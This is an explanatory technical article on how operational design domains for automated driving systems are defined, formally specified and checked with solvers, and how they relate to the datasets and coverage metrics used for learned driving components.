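# Operational design domains for learned driving functions: how they are specified, and how departures are detected on the road

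## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which a manufacturer has designed an automated driving system, including certain kinds of road and weather and a range of speeds. Engineers use the ODD to decide what to test, and regulators use it to establish where a system may safely drive. On the road, the system must not switch on outside these conditions, and when they end it must stop driving or hand over to a person.

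A person with a driving licence can drive on a motorway or a village street, in fog or at night, but an automated system may be fit only for motorways in good weather. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot is one such system. It does all the driving on a motorway, while the person in the driver's seat stays ready to take over.

Drive Pilot's commercial position is uncertain. The February 2026 blog post *levels of autonomous driving 2026* reports that Mercedes-Benz paused the system with that year's S-Class facelift, after low demand, high sensor costs and the bankruptcy of Luminar, which supplied its laser sensors. A blog is a weak source for a company's plans. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Mercedes-Benz is introducing MB.Drive Assist Pro, a driver-assistance system, in selected Californian cities from December 2026, which is consistent with the blog's account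 but doesn't confirm it. Drive Pilot is still a useful example because much of its design deals with the moment when its operating conditions are no longer met.

### Who drives, and who takes over

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineers' association SAE International, known in the field as J3016. It defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. The driving task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling, but not choosing the destination or departure time. Automatic emergency braking does not make a car automated in this sense, because it intervenes only momentarily and does not change the driver's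 role.

J3016 sorts systems into six levels according to who does what.

| Level | Who drives | Who responds to a fault or the end of the ODD | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person | The person | No limits |
| 1 | A person; the system handles steering or speed | The person | Limited |
| 2 | A person, who supervises; the system handles steering and speed | The person | Limited |
| 3 | The ADS | A person, on request | Limited |
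| 4 | The ADS | The ADS | Limited |
| 5 | The ADS | The ADS | No limits |

The manufacturer assigns the level to express a design intention, and SAE International states that no set of tests could establish the level from outside. A higher level does not necessarily mean a harder technical problem. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on enclosed tracks, where barriers keep out other traffic, while a Level 3 system on open roads must handle far more, including mixed traffic and bad weather. A buyer or regulator therefore learns little from the level without also knowing the ODD.

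Drive Pilot is a Level 3 system, and J3016 sets out how such a system should behave. The system engages only after checking that it is inside its ODD. Once engaged, it performs the whole driving task, and the person need not supervise. When the system determines that it is about to leave its ODD, or detects a fault that affects its driving, it issues a request to intervene. It can then keep driving for at least several seconds while the person takes over.

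In J3016, SAE International calls the response to a fault or an ODD exit the fallback. The standard's examples of triggers for motorway systems include a traffic jam clearing, a crash scene blocking the way, lane markings staying illegible for too long, and a radar sensor failing. After a tyre blow-out, the system may issue no request to intervene, and under J3016 the person is expected to notice the pull on the car and act. If the person ignores a request, some vehicles stop in their lane.

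At Level 4, the ADS must manage the fallback alone by bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may stop in its lane, stop on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on, or return to the depot. The ADS may temporarily operate outside its ODD during this manoeuvre, which is sensible because the end of the ODD is often the reason for the manoeuvre.

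### The standard definition

J3016 defines the ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system" (or a single feature of one) "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include, but are not limited to, restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that drives only within a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Another is a motorway driving system that needs slow traffic, fair weather, good lane markings and no roadworks.

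A car may offer several features, and each has exactly one ODD, however many variables describe it. A feature works as designed only when every variable meets its criterion. The limits usually reflect what the technology can do, but SAE International notes that they may also reflect business considerations such as revenue and risk management. A system would therefore not necessarily fail in a condition that its ODD excludes.

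The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), appeared in September 2026 with new short descriptions of the levels. Level 3, for instance, is now described as automated driving "under defined conditions", with a person needed after an alert or an evident malfunction. According to the edition's published summary, these descriptions are not the definitions of the levels. The summary does not make clear whether the definition of the ODD changed, so the wording above is from the 2021 edition.

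In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) objects that the 2021 wording of J3016 never defines "operating condition" or "restriction", and does not relate the ODD to the wider world it is part of. Two engineering teams could read the same ODD differently and both claim to follow the standard. Shakeri proposes defining the wider world first.

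### The domain as a set

The operational domain is all the terrain, infrastructure, weather and traffic that a vehicle could encounter, whether or not it was designed for them. The operational design domain (ODD) is the subset of those conditions in which engineers designed a particular system to operate safely.

Shakeri works through a small example, which can serve as a much simplified Drive Pilot. The system may drive only on motorways, only where there are no pedestrians, and only at up to 60 km/h. Three attributes are enough to describe this. Road type takes one of three values (motorway, regional or rural), the presence of a pedestrian is true or false, and speed is a number. If D₁ to Dₙ are the sets of values that the attributes can take, the operational domain (OD) is the set of all their combinations:

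OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

With road type and pedestrians alone there are six combinations, and the ODD contains one of them, a motorway without a pedestrian. Adding speed makes the combinations infinite, and nobody can list them. A specification gets round this with a finite number of statements about the attributes:

- S₁: road type = motorway
- S₂: pedestrian present = false
- S₃: speed < 60 km/h

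The ODD is then every element of the operational domain for which S₁, S₂ and S₃ are all true. Precision matters even in this simple example, because the prose version allows speeds "up to" 60 km/h, which would ordinarily include 60, while the formal version excludes it.

The current operational domain (COD) is the combination of values that holds at the vehicle's own position at this moment. The vehicle is inside its ODD exactly when the COD is a member of it:

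COD ∈ ODD ⇔ S₁, S₂ and S₃ are all true of the COD

A car in slow motorway traffic might have the COD (motorway, false, 45 km/h), which is inside the ODD. If someone gets out of a broken-down van and walks along the carriageway, the COD becomes (motorway, true, 45 km/h). This change makes one of the ODD's statements false, which is enough for an ODD exit.

One difficulty with the formula is that membership changes only at the moment the vehicle leaves the domain, while a Level 3 system has to warn its user beforehand. A car at 60 km/h covers about 17 metres a second, so a ten-second warning, for example, requires knowledge of the road nearly 170 metres ahead. Shakeri's local operational domain, a more general quantity, could express this because it gives the attribute values at any time and place, not only at the vehicle's present position. But those values still have to be obtained, and a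 map can show where the motorway ends but not where a pedestrian will appear.

It is also unclear whether a short interruption counts as leaving the ODD. On a strict reading, a system that needs visible lane markings leaves its ODD as soon as they fade. On SAE International's looser view, the ADS may bridge a brief gap by using its map or following the car in front, and the gap need not count as an exit. The two views are compatible if the specification includes the tolerance, for example by allowing markings to disappear for a stated number of seconds. Shakeri's simple grammar does not include such timed statements, which Shakeri leaves to later work.

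A third problem is that the specification omits attributes. If the jam clears and other cars accelerate to 120 km/h, the simplified Drive Pilot could hold 59 km/h indefinitely and still satisfy all three statements, although it would now be an obstacle. In J3016's example of a traffic-jam feature, clearing traffic counts as an ODD exit. Specifying that exit requires an attribute for traffic density, which the three statements lack. Shakeri explicitly states a rule for such gaps, the "permissive assumption", under which a specification allows every value of any attribute it does not mention. Under this assumption, the three statements permit snow, darkness and thick smoke. Standards bodies, including ISO (2023) in its standard 34503, have drawn up long lists of attributes to help engineers avoid such oversights.

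### Places and frequencies

The area of operation is the territory in which a vehicle runs, such as the part of a city that a robotaxi service covers. An ODD, by contrast, may describe kinds of road without naming specific ones. J3016 blurs the distinction by counting geographical restrictions as part of the ODD, and the two nearly coincide for a truck that only drives one route from a port to a depot. In other cases, the area of operation can be limited when the ODD is not. SAE International gives the example of a system that could drive on every road in the United States but is legally barred from crossing into Canada or Mexico. It still counts as Level 5, with no ODD limits, because the restriction doesn't reflect a limit on its ability. It matters more for safety that the area can also change while the ODD stays the same. A manufacturer can extend a motorway system to another country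 without changing its ODD, because the system still drives only on motorways, even though the traffic there may behave quite differently.

Unlike these terms, the operational profile describes how often each condition, and each combination of conditions, occurs in actual use. An ODD that permits light rain is the same whether it rains on one day in twenty or one day in five.

The safety of the system is not the same in both cases. Let P(c) be the share of driving that takes place in condition c, and r(c) the rate of serious errors in that condition. The overall rate is

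R = Σ P(c) · r(c)

Suppose a hypothetical system makes 1 serious error per million kilometres on dry roads and 10 in light rain. If 5% of its driving is in rain, the overall rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 errors per million kilometres. If 20% is in rain, the rate is 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 10 = 2.8. The rate almost doubles even though the software is unchanged and the car never leaves its ODD.

The real environment can depart from the specified one in two ways. The vehicle may leave the permitted conditions, which puts the COD outside the ODD, or the permitted conditions may start to occur in different proportions while the COD stays inside the ODD. In principle, a check in a single vehicle can detect an exit if the sensors can measure the relevant attributes, but a change in proportions can be detected only from data on many journeys.

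### Why learning makes this harder

Many driving functions are now learned from data. A hand-written lane-keeping rule, by contrast, might steer towards the midpoint between two lane lines whenever the camera finds both. A reviewer can read that condition in the code, ask what happens when one line is missing, and add "both lane lines visible" to the ODD.

A neural network trained to do the same job contains no such line. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the network's output matches the recorded examples well enough. The network works under some conditions and fails under others, but nobody wrote those conditions down, and engineers can't easily find them by reading the weights. For example, if nearly all the recordings came from motorways where lorries keep to the right-hand lane, the network may depend on that pattern even though no engineer chose this.

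Let V be the set of situations in which the learned function actually performs acceptably. The manufacturer claims that the whole ODD lies inside V. An engineer can argue for this partly from the code for the hand-written rule, but for the network the argument has to come from data and tests. The boundary of V may also depend on attributes that the specification does not include, so the network can handle one moment on the road and fail at another with the same COD. The permissive assumption worsens this problem, because a specification that omits lorry drivers' habits permits all of them. Engineers can also test whether an input resembles the training data, and call it out-of-distribution if it does not, but that check is separate from comparing the COD with the ODD.

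A learned function can also make more errors overall when a rare condition becomes more common. Training usually minimises the average error over the examples, so a network can do badly in a condition that makes up 1% of the data and still have a low average error. If that condition later makes up 10% of the driving, the fleet spends ten times as much of its time where the network may do badly.

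## Writing the domain down so that a machine can check it

The three statements for the simplified Drive Pilot are precise enough for a computer to evaluate. A real ODD needs many more attributes, and the manufacturer, the test laboratory and the regulator must all understand each one the same way. They must also agree on how to treat conditions the specification does not mention, and they need help finding mistakes in a document that may be too long to check by eye.

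### A common list of attributes

ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), usually called ISO 34503, supplies a taxonomy, a tree of attributes from which engineers can build an ODD. The tree has three main branches. Scenery elements, such as roads and traffic lights, stay in one place. A lifting bridge therefore counts as scenery, even though it opens and closes. Environmental conditions include weather, light, particles in the air and data connections. Dynamic elements move, and include the automated vehicle itself.

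| Branch | Sample attribute | Values or unit |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type | Motorway, slip road, parking space and others |
| Scenery | Lane marking | Clear, blurred, none or temporary |
| Scenery | Curve | Radius |
| Environment | Rainfall | Millimetres per hour (mm/h) |
| Environment | Wind | Metres per second |
| Environment | Illumination | Lux |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users | Kinds present |
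| Dynamic elements | The automated vehicle | Speed |

Engineers may extend the tree, but they must supply an objective measurement for every attribute. The dynamic branch covers which road users are present, while ISO leaves their behaviour to test scenarios. The French government's transport directorate, DGITM (2022), compared national and international frameworks and found that they agreed on describing road geometry but differed on whether visibility and traffic density belong in an ODD.

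Much of the structure predates the ISO standard. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, set out the same three branches in PAS 1883, a specification from the British Standards Institution (BSI). The current version, BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), is now a guide to applying ISO 34503 rather than a separate taxonomy. According to the scope statement in BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, the guide adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

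ISO 34503 and both editions of PAS 1883 leave out monitoring requirements. ISO 34503 does require engineers to define attributes so that the ADS can determine whether it is still inside its ODD, but it does not specify how, or how accurately, a vehicle should measure rain or the state of the lane markings.

### Conditions that nobody listed

Suppose an ODD permits light and moderate rain and does not mention hail. Under the permissive assumption, the car may drive in hail. A restrictive ODD lists the conditions in which the system may drive and excludes everything else, so the car may not drive in hail.

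The difference between a restrictive and a permissive ODD is easiest to see when the ODD is blank. ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes that writes data standards for vehicle development, worked through this case in a concept paper. A blank restrictive ODD includes nothing, while a blank permissive one includes the whole taxonomy, even lanes 1.50 metres wide, which few cars could use.

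Adding a term to the taxonomy can change what an existing ODD covers. In ASAM's example, a taxonomy has four grades of rainfall, from low to thunderstorm, and someone later adds a fifth, "cloud burst". A restrictive ODD that allows only low and medium rain still excludes cloudbursts, but a permissive ODD that does not mention them now includes them, even though nobody has changed the ODD or the car.

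*Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), by the British innovation centre Connected Places Catapult, proposes a partial remedy. Every ODD description would name the one version of the language it is written in, and the software would show any change of meaning when someone moves the description to a newer version.

The Catapult also makes the main argument for restrictive lists. J3016 defines the ODD as the conditions for which engineers specifically designed the system, and they are unlikely to have designed it for a condition they did not foresee. ASAM quotes this argument and recommends restrictive mode as the overall setting, though it accepts that permissive mode can be convenient for a very wide ODD. The argument seems right for a safety document, because whoever wants to add a condition should have to justify it.

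Even a restrictive list allows more than it appears to. Under ISO 34503, including an attribute also includes all its subdivisions, so an ODD that simply allows "rain" allows rain of any intensity. If the system can handle only light rain, which ISO defines as less than 2.5 mm/h, the ODD has to specify that limit. Similarly, including a zone includes everything inside it unless the engineer explicitly excludes something.

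The check in software can also differ from the rule on paper. To make the three Drive Pilot statements restrictive, engineers would have to add a default, such as smoke = none, for every omitted attribute. They can do this only for attributes in the taxonomy. A condition missing from the taxonomy is outside the ODD on paper, but the software has no variable for it and cannot respond to it.

### Limits that depend on one another

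Many limits hold only in combination with others. Consider a hypothetical motorway system with five attributes: road type, speed v in km/h, rain rate r in mm/h, whether the lane markings are visible (m), and whether it is night (n). Its rules are:

- R₁: road = motorway
- R₂: v ≤ 95
- R₃: r ≤ 5
- R₄: m = true
- R₅: n → r ≤ 2

The arrow in R₅ means "if it is night, then the rain rate is at most 2 mm/h". By day the rule is true whatever the rain rate. The whole ODD is the conjunction of the five rules, where ∧ means "and":

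ODD = R₁ ∧ R₂ ∧ R₃ ∧ R₄ ∧ R₅

Two CODs that differ only in the time of day give different results.

| COD | Road | Speed | Rain | Markings | Night | Rule broken | In the ODD? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Motorway | 90 km/h | 3 mm/h | Visible | No | None | Yes |
| B | Motorway | 90 km/h | 3 mm/h | Visible | Yes | R₅ | No |

Suppose the manufacturer tested the system in rain of up to 5 mm/h by day, but only up to 2 mm/h at night. An engineer who summarises those tests one attribute at a time would write "rain from 0 to 5 mm/h, day and night". Each value is correct, but an ODD built from these separate ranges has no R₅ and admits COD B, a combination that nobody tested. A coverage report that counted each attribute separately would not show the gap either, because the tests included night driving and, by day, rain of 3 mm/h.

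The early standards treated such dependencies as optional. Khastgir's example in PAS 1883 was a system that may travel at 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain, and the specification noted that engineers may define the relationship in a prescribed format. In ISO 34503 they must do so. (ISO kept the two numbers but changed the unit to km/h, which makes the example a much slower vehicle.)

A map of approved roads cannot easily replace such rules. As the Catapult points out, a ban on rural roads at night would need one map for day and another for night, and the roads change over time.

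Writing a rule for every combination would be impractical, since twenty attributes with two values each form 190 pairs of attributes and more than a million complete combinations. Engineers therefore write dependencies where they have reason to expect an interaction, so a formal ODD contains only the interactions they thought of.

### Finding mistakes with a solver

A satisfiability solver is a program that searches for values that make a set of rules true. It returns "sat" if such values exist, and can give an example, or "unsat" if none do. For R₁ to R₅, it might return a motorway at 80 km/h on a dry day with visible markings, which would show that the ODD is not empty.

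Suppose another team worries about slow cars holding up traffic and adds a rule:

- R₆: road = motorway → v ≥ 100

R₁ requires a motorway, so R₆ requires a speed of at least 100 km/h, but R₂ allows at most 95 km/h. Each rule looks reasonable by itself, but no speed satisfies both R₂ and R₆, so a system that obeyed all six rules could never switch on. The solver therefore returns "unsat".

A contradiction that affects only part of the domain is easier to miss. If the team had written R₆ as n → v ≥ 100, the system could never drive at night. The solver would still return "sat", because daytime driving satisfies all the rules. To expose this mistake, an engineer has to add n = true and run the solver again, and repeat this check for every other condition the ODD is supposed to include.

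The solver can also find the missing night rule. Write the tested conditions as

T = (by day ∧ r ≤ 5) ∨ (at night ∧ r ≤ 2)

where ∨ means "or". The engineer then searches for a situation that satisfies R₁ to R₄ but lies outside T. COD B is one such situation. With R₅ in place the same search returns "unsat", which in this case is good news.

*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) automates the preparation for such checks. Engineers commonly write ODDs in YAML, a text format of names and values that people can read without much training, but solvers require a logical notation called SMT-LIB. Translating by hand is slow and error-prone. VeriODD translates both the ODD and the COD into SMT-LIB and passes the result to the solver Z3.

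Rafie and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a parking assistant that supports curved parking areas longer than 12 metres. The assistant does not support areas with puddles or snow if they are also on the hard shoulder or partly in the car's own lane. The COD was a curved, snow-covered area 13 metres long on the hard shoulder. The solver returned "unsat", so the situation was outside the ODD. When they checked only the supported conditions, the solver returned "sat", because the length and curve were acceptable.

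They also ran 145 tests that compared the tool's translations with expected ones. To measure speed, they checked between 10 and 5,000 CODs against an ODD with 6 variables and another with 1,000. Running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of CODs. The tool also worked on a carmaker's specifications, which the team can't publish because of a confidentiality agreement. This is reasonable evidence that the translation is reliable, but it isn't evidence about whether the limits in an ODD are the right ones.

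VeriODD combines the COD with the ODD and checks whether the two can be true together. If a sensor fails in a moving car and the COD has no value for rain, the solver can assign one. For COD B it could assign 0 mm/h and return "sat", so the car would pass the check without a rain measurement. Engineers can prevent this by adding a second query that checks whether any possible value would put the car outside its ODD. If both queries return "sat", the measurements are not enough to tell whether the car is inside its ODD, and a cautious design would treat that as an ODD exit.

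### Checking values and exchanging files

A solver cannot detect a mistake that leaves the rules consistent, such as typing 950 instead of 95 in R₂. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) addressed this kind of mistake with Pkl, a language Apple developed for writing and checking configuration files.

Skoglund and colleagues turned ISO 34503 into a set of templates, each with permitted types and ranges. Lane width, for example, must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres. The direction of travel has no default, so the user must specify right-hand or left-hand. To demonstrate the check, they set the highest permitted speed limit for a lane at 30 and then entered 31. Pkl rejected the file and identified the value and the line with the broken constraint.

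If an engineer does not set the lane width, it defaults to 2.7 metres, and the finished file looks the same as if someone had chosen that value.

Skoglund and colleagues judged their approach against eight criteria of their own and found that it met five fully and three in part. Pkl has no built-in version history, for instance, and engineers must translate ISO's definitions into the templates carefully to preserve their meaning. They describe the work as a proof of concept that may contain errors, and they deliberately limited it to producing restrictive ODDs.

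ASAM OpenODD is meant to give all such tools a common format. ASAM began turning its concept paper into a standard in August 2022 and released version 1.0.0, the current version, free of charge in April 2025 (ASAM, 2025). OpenODD defines a data model that engineers can write out in YAML, in a spreadsheet or in ASAM's language for test scenarios. They can use it to describe the ODD, the COD and the conditions where a vehicle will run, which ISO calls the target operational domain. Skoglund and colleagues left compatibility with OpenODD to later work, and Rafie and colleagues had not yet fully aligned VeriODD with it, so neither tool is a test of the new standard.

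The potential benefit is clearest when a city and a manufacturer each write a specification. In an example from ASAM's concept paper, a city expects traffic at up to 60 km/h that is sometimes dense and includes cyclists but no lorries, as well as occasional fog and snow. A vehicle's ODD covers speeds of up to 50 km/h, medium traffic and rain, but no cyclists. Comparing the two files shows that the vehicle cannot handle the city's dense traffic, cyclists, fog or snow, so it is not allowed to drive itself there.

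The two speeds do not conflict. The 50 km/h is the vehicle's own top speed, and a slow vehicle can still be safe if it copes with others doing 60 km/h. Software that compared only the numbers would wrongly report another mismatch. A common format therefore helps only if both parties also use each attribute for the same quantity.

### Finding limits by exclusion

None of these tools supplies the limits. One way to find them is to start with the whole operational domain and remove the regions where the vehicle cannot be safe. Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri developed this method at SETLabs Research in Munich and the German Aerospace Center (DLR), and describe it in *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*.

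In this method, engineers use regulations and traffic rules to work out what the vehicle must be able to do, and then what its sensors must detect. Next, they examine how each attribute, such as darkness or fog, affects the chosen sensors. Where the sensors fall short, the engineers either improve them or remove that condition from the ODD, and repeat the analysis if necessary.

Eichenseer and colleagues applied this to an automated lane-keeping system. UN Regulation No. 157 permits such systems to drive at up to 130 km/h, and at that speed the sensors must detect objects at least 150 metres ahead. In the driving simulator CARLA, the team measured detection range by day and at night for a camera alone and for a camera combined with lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

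| Sensors | Range by day | Range at night |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 204.8 m | 135.0 m |
| Camera and lidar | 204.8 m | 193.4 m |

At night the camera alone is 15 metres short, so the manufacturer can either add lidar or exclude night driving. For the camera-only car, Eichenseer and colleagues added a statement excluding night driving.

This may exclude more than necessary, because the regulation sets the required range according to speed. For example, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 148 metres to stop from 130 km/h, but about 128 metres from 120 km/h. A range of 135 metres would therefore be enough for this car at 120 km/h. A dependency such as n → v ≤ 120 would keep night driving in the ODD at speeds up to 120 km/h.

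A more serious weakness is that exclusion is permissive, so any condition the engineers do not analyse remains in the domain. The simulations varied only the light and the sensors, so thick fog by day would remain in this ODD until someone studied it. Eichenseer and colleagues acknowledge that rain and fog need the same analysis but leave those measurements to manufacturers.

A learned function may also fail to recognise what the sensors pick up, even when their detection range is sufficient. The method looks most useful early in development, for deciding which conditions are not worth testing. The remaining conditions still need tests, and the final ODD could be a restrictive list of the conditions in which the system passed.

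### "Heavy rain" and "visible markings"

All of this assumes that each attribute has a definite value. ASAM requires a binary boundary, so that every situation is either inside or outside the ODD, and it requires units for any quantity that has them. Definitions can still diverge, as they do in ASAM's own concept paper. One example defines heavy rain as more than 5 mm/h with drops larger than 1 mm, but elsewhere the paper uses a threshold of 7.6 mm/h from the lexicon of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium. Rain of 6 mm/h with 2 mm drops is therefore heavy under the first definition and moderate under the second. Another example sets the limit for "too cold" at 20 °C in one notation and −20 °C in the other, and a solver would accept either value.

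ISO says that whoever writes the ODD must provide the measurement. For rain, the ODD needs an averaging period as well as a limit. If 2 mm falls in ten minutes and the rain then stops, the rate is 12 mm/h averaged over those ten minutes but only 2 mm/h averaged over the hour, so the motorway system's limit of 5 mm/h is exceeded in the first case but not in the second. The ODD may also need a duration. ISO allows a boundary such as "up to 2 min of heavy rainfall", which again leaves "heavy" to be defined. BSI's 2025 guide includes detailed examples of how to describe rain and wind in space and time.

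Most instruments are less precise than a well-defined boundary. If a rain sensor can be wrong by 1 mm/h, a reading of 4.5 mm/h could mean a true rate of 5.5 mm/h, which is above a 5 mm/h limit. The manufacturer can allow for this error by having the system hand over at a reading of 4 mm/h. This would exclude some driving that is probably safe, but it would make a binary rule workable with an imperfect sensor.

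An alternative is to describe weather by its effect, such as how far one can see. The Catapult compares the two approaches. Physical quantities such as drop size are better inputs for models of the vehicle, but forecasts and historical records rarely contain them in enough detail, and non-experts find them hard to interpret. Visibility is easier to understand, but the same weather can affect a camera and a lidar quite differently, so a single figure may not describe both.

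This choice is harder for lane markings, because ISO's categories of clear and blurred have no obvious numerical boundary. An engineer could define "visible" physically, by the contrast between the paint and the road surface. Defining it as whatever the car's own lane detector finds would be easy to apply but circular, because the learned function's output would then determine whether the function was within its own ODD. If the function mistook a tar seam for a painted line, R₄ would count as satisfied while the car was steering by the wrong line. An independent measure of contrast would avoid the circularity, but the car would still need a way to obtain it.

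Conditions must also be measurable early enough. The Catapult suggests that a Level 4 system's ODD should contain only conditions that one can predict before the vehicle commits to entering them. An ODD that included multi-lane motorways but excluded being overtaken would not meet this requirement, because another driver could overtake at any moment. R₄ meets it for worn paint, which a map can record in advance, but not for markings hidden by spray from a lorry.

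## Relating the domain to the data of a learned component

A rain sensor's reading can be compared directly with a limit such as "rain up to 5 mm/h", but a camera network receives only pixels. Rain changes those pixels through streaks in the air, drops on the lens, reflections from the wet road and spray from other vehicles. Before engineers can train or test the network against the limit, they must decide which image properties matter, label the images they have, and work out how many they need of each kind.

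### From rain to pixels

In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive image requirements from the ODD of an aircraft landing system. Their network finds the runway in pictures from a camera in the aircraft's nose. The ODD for the whole system is a cone of approach positions, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the point where the pilot aims to land, with limits on the aircraft's angles. They can convert the cone geometrically because the aircraft's position and the camera's focal length determine where the runway appears in the picture. No such formula exists for weather, so they suggest expressing it as ranges of contrast and brightness, with a rationale for the translation.

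A road version for the 5 mm/h limit might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Step | Result for "rain up to 5 mm/h" | What the step loses |
|---|---|---|
| Image property | Lower contrast, streaks, drops on the lens | The cause, since fog or a dirty lens also lowers contrast |
| Label | None, light or moderate rain | The rate within each grade |
| Sample count | At least 500 images of each grade | Whether the images come from 500 showers or one |

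A dataset could therefore cover the whole range of contrast and contain no rain at all, if the low-contrast images all came from fog.

The labels are often missing too. Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, examined what engineers can find out about existing driving datasets. Few datasets record the exact weather, and the rest give a general indication at best. Engineers can look up the time and place afterwards in Open-Meteo, a weather service, but its historical values come from meteorological models and may not match what the car drove through, so they are a poor basis for deciding whether a local shower was above or below 5 mm/h. Road layout is much easier to find because OpenStreetMap supplies it, but roadworks rarely have labels and appear in no comparable database.

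Kroth and colleagues use the term "recorded ODD" for the conditions that the sensors captured. They compare it with the defined ODD and plan further drives to fill the gaps. *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* describes a partly automated alternative in which AI models search the images for each ODD attribute. This would save much labelling, but the result would depend on how well another learned model recognises attributes such as rain.

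### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

For road vehicles, the main guidance is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800. It covers safety-related AI in series-production vehicles, whether or not they drive themselves. A central term is the input space, the range of inputs an AI component has to handle. Hawkins's worked example for BSI, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025), describes the input space at two levels. The semantic level covers conditions in the world, specified as in ISO 34503, and the syntactic level covers the format of the data, such as image size and resolution.

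According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers derive the component's safety requirements from sources that include this input space, the vehicle's safety requirements, and weaknesses that appear in operation. If the component meets its requirements in only part of the input space, the developers must report this to the engineers responsible for the larger system, who can then add a safeguard or narrow the ODD.

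As Hawkins restates the rules on data, developers must define a lifecycle for their datasets, from collection to maintenance. They must analyse the data for shortcomings that could make the component unsafe, write requirements that prevent or mitigate those shortcomings, and keep these requirements traceable to the component's safety requirements.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists nine properties that dataset requirements should address, including completeness, representativeness and independence. Training and test data are not independent if, for example, neighbouring frames of one video end up in both. The paper's sample requirements include at least 10,000 fully annotated images, and pedestrians who are no more than 70% hidden. Both are easy to check, but a dataset can meet them without covering the conditions the vehicle will encounter.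 All 10,000 images could show dry weather, and the vehicle will still meet pedestrians who are 80% hidden behind parked cars.

Hawkins works through the whole chain of requirements for a component that recognises traffic signs on British roads. An analysis of the vehicle first establishes how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. The component must therefore detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. Hawkins then converts the requirements for missed signs, false detections and position into a single requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

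With a 95% detection rate per frame, the chance of missing a sign in several consecutive frames depends heavily on how the misses are distributed. If they were independent, the chance of missing it in five frames in a row would be 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. But consecutive frames show the same sign in the same fog or behind the same branch, so misses are likely to cluster. A component could miss one sign in twenty in every frame and still reach 95%.

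The score must hold across six features, including rain, fog and glare. Rain is graded "none, low, med, high" without specified rates, so a "med" label does not show whether the rain in an image is within a limit of 5 mm/h. The data consist of about 52,000 images from German roads. The developers remove signs that Britain does not use, but this does not add the British signs that Germany lacks, and a component may perform differently in another country for other reasons too. They have too few images of heavy rain, so they create more with generative AI and check a random sample of the generated images.

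None of these numbers comes from ISO/PAS 8800. ISO explains in the document's introduction that AI has too many uses in vehicles, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements. The manufacturer must instead construct an argument for its own project. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 more fundamentally for assuming that someone has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for its components. According to the framework, this has not been done for Level 3 systems. Without a target error rate, nobody can calculate how many test images are enough.

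### Counting combinations

Dataset coverage is the share of the ODD's conditions, or combinations of conditions, that appear in a dataset. The simplest version counts single values, but as the missing night rule in the motorway example showed, limits often depend on combinations. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) gives a general definition. If U_t is the set of all valid combinations of t attribute values, and D_t is the set of those that appear in the dataset D, coverage is

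CC_t(D) = |D_t| / |U_t|

Suppose an ODD has ten attributes with four values each, and every combination is valid.

| Values considered together (t) | Calculation | Combinations to cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 × 4 | 40 |
| 2 | 45 × 4² | 720 |
| 3 | 120 × 4³ | 7,680 |
| 10 | 4¹⁰ | 1,048,576 |

Suppose a domain has ten attributes with four possible values each. There are 45 ways to choose two attributes, and each choice allows 16 pairs of values, which makes 720 pairs in total. Every image has one value for each attribute, so it covers 45 pairs, and a few dozen well-chosen images can cover all 720. Covering every full combination would take more than a million images. For this reason, *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) proposed pairwise coverage for driving datasets, on the condition that every image has a label for every attribute. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification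 for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also anticipates pairwise coverage in aviation.

Hawkins's example is stricter and requires samples for every viable combination of the six features. There are at most 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 such combinations. The features should also be present for each of the 43 types of sign, which gives up to 74,304 combinations, more than the 52,000 images.

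Pairwise coverage is feasible, but it can miss any failure that needs three conditions at once. Consider three test images:

- night, heavy rain, clear lane markings
- night, dry, worn lane markings
- day, heavy rain, worn lane markings

Together, the three tests cover night with heavy rain, night with worn markings, and heavy rain with worn markings, but none combines all three conditions. A network that fails only when all three occur together would pass every test.

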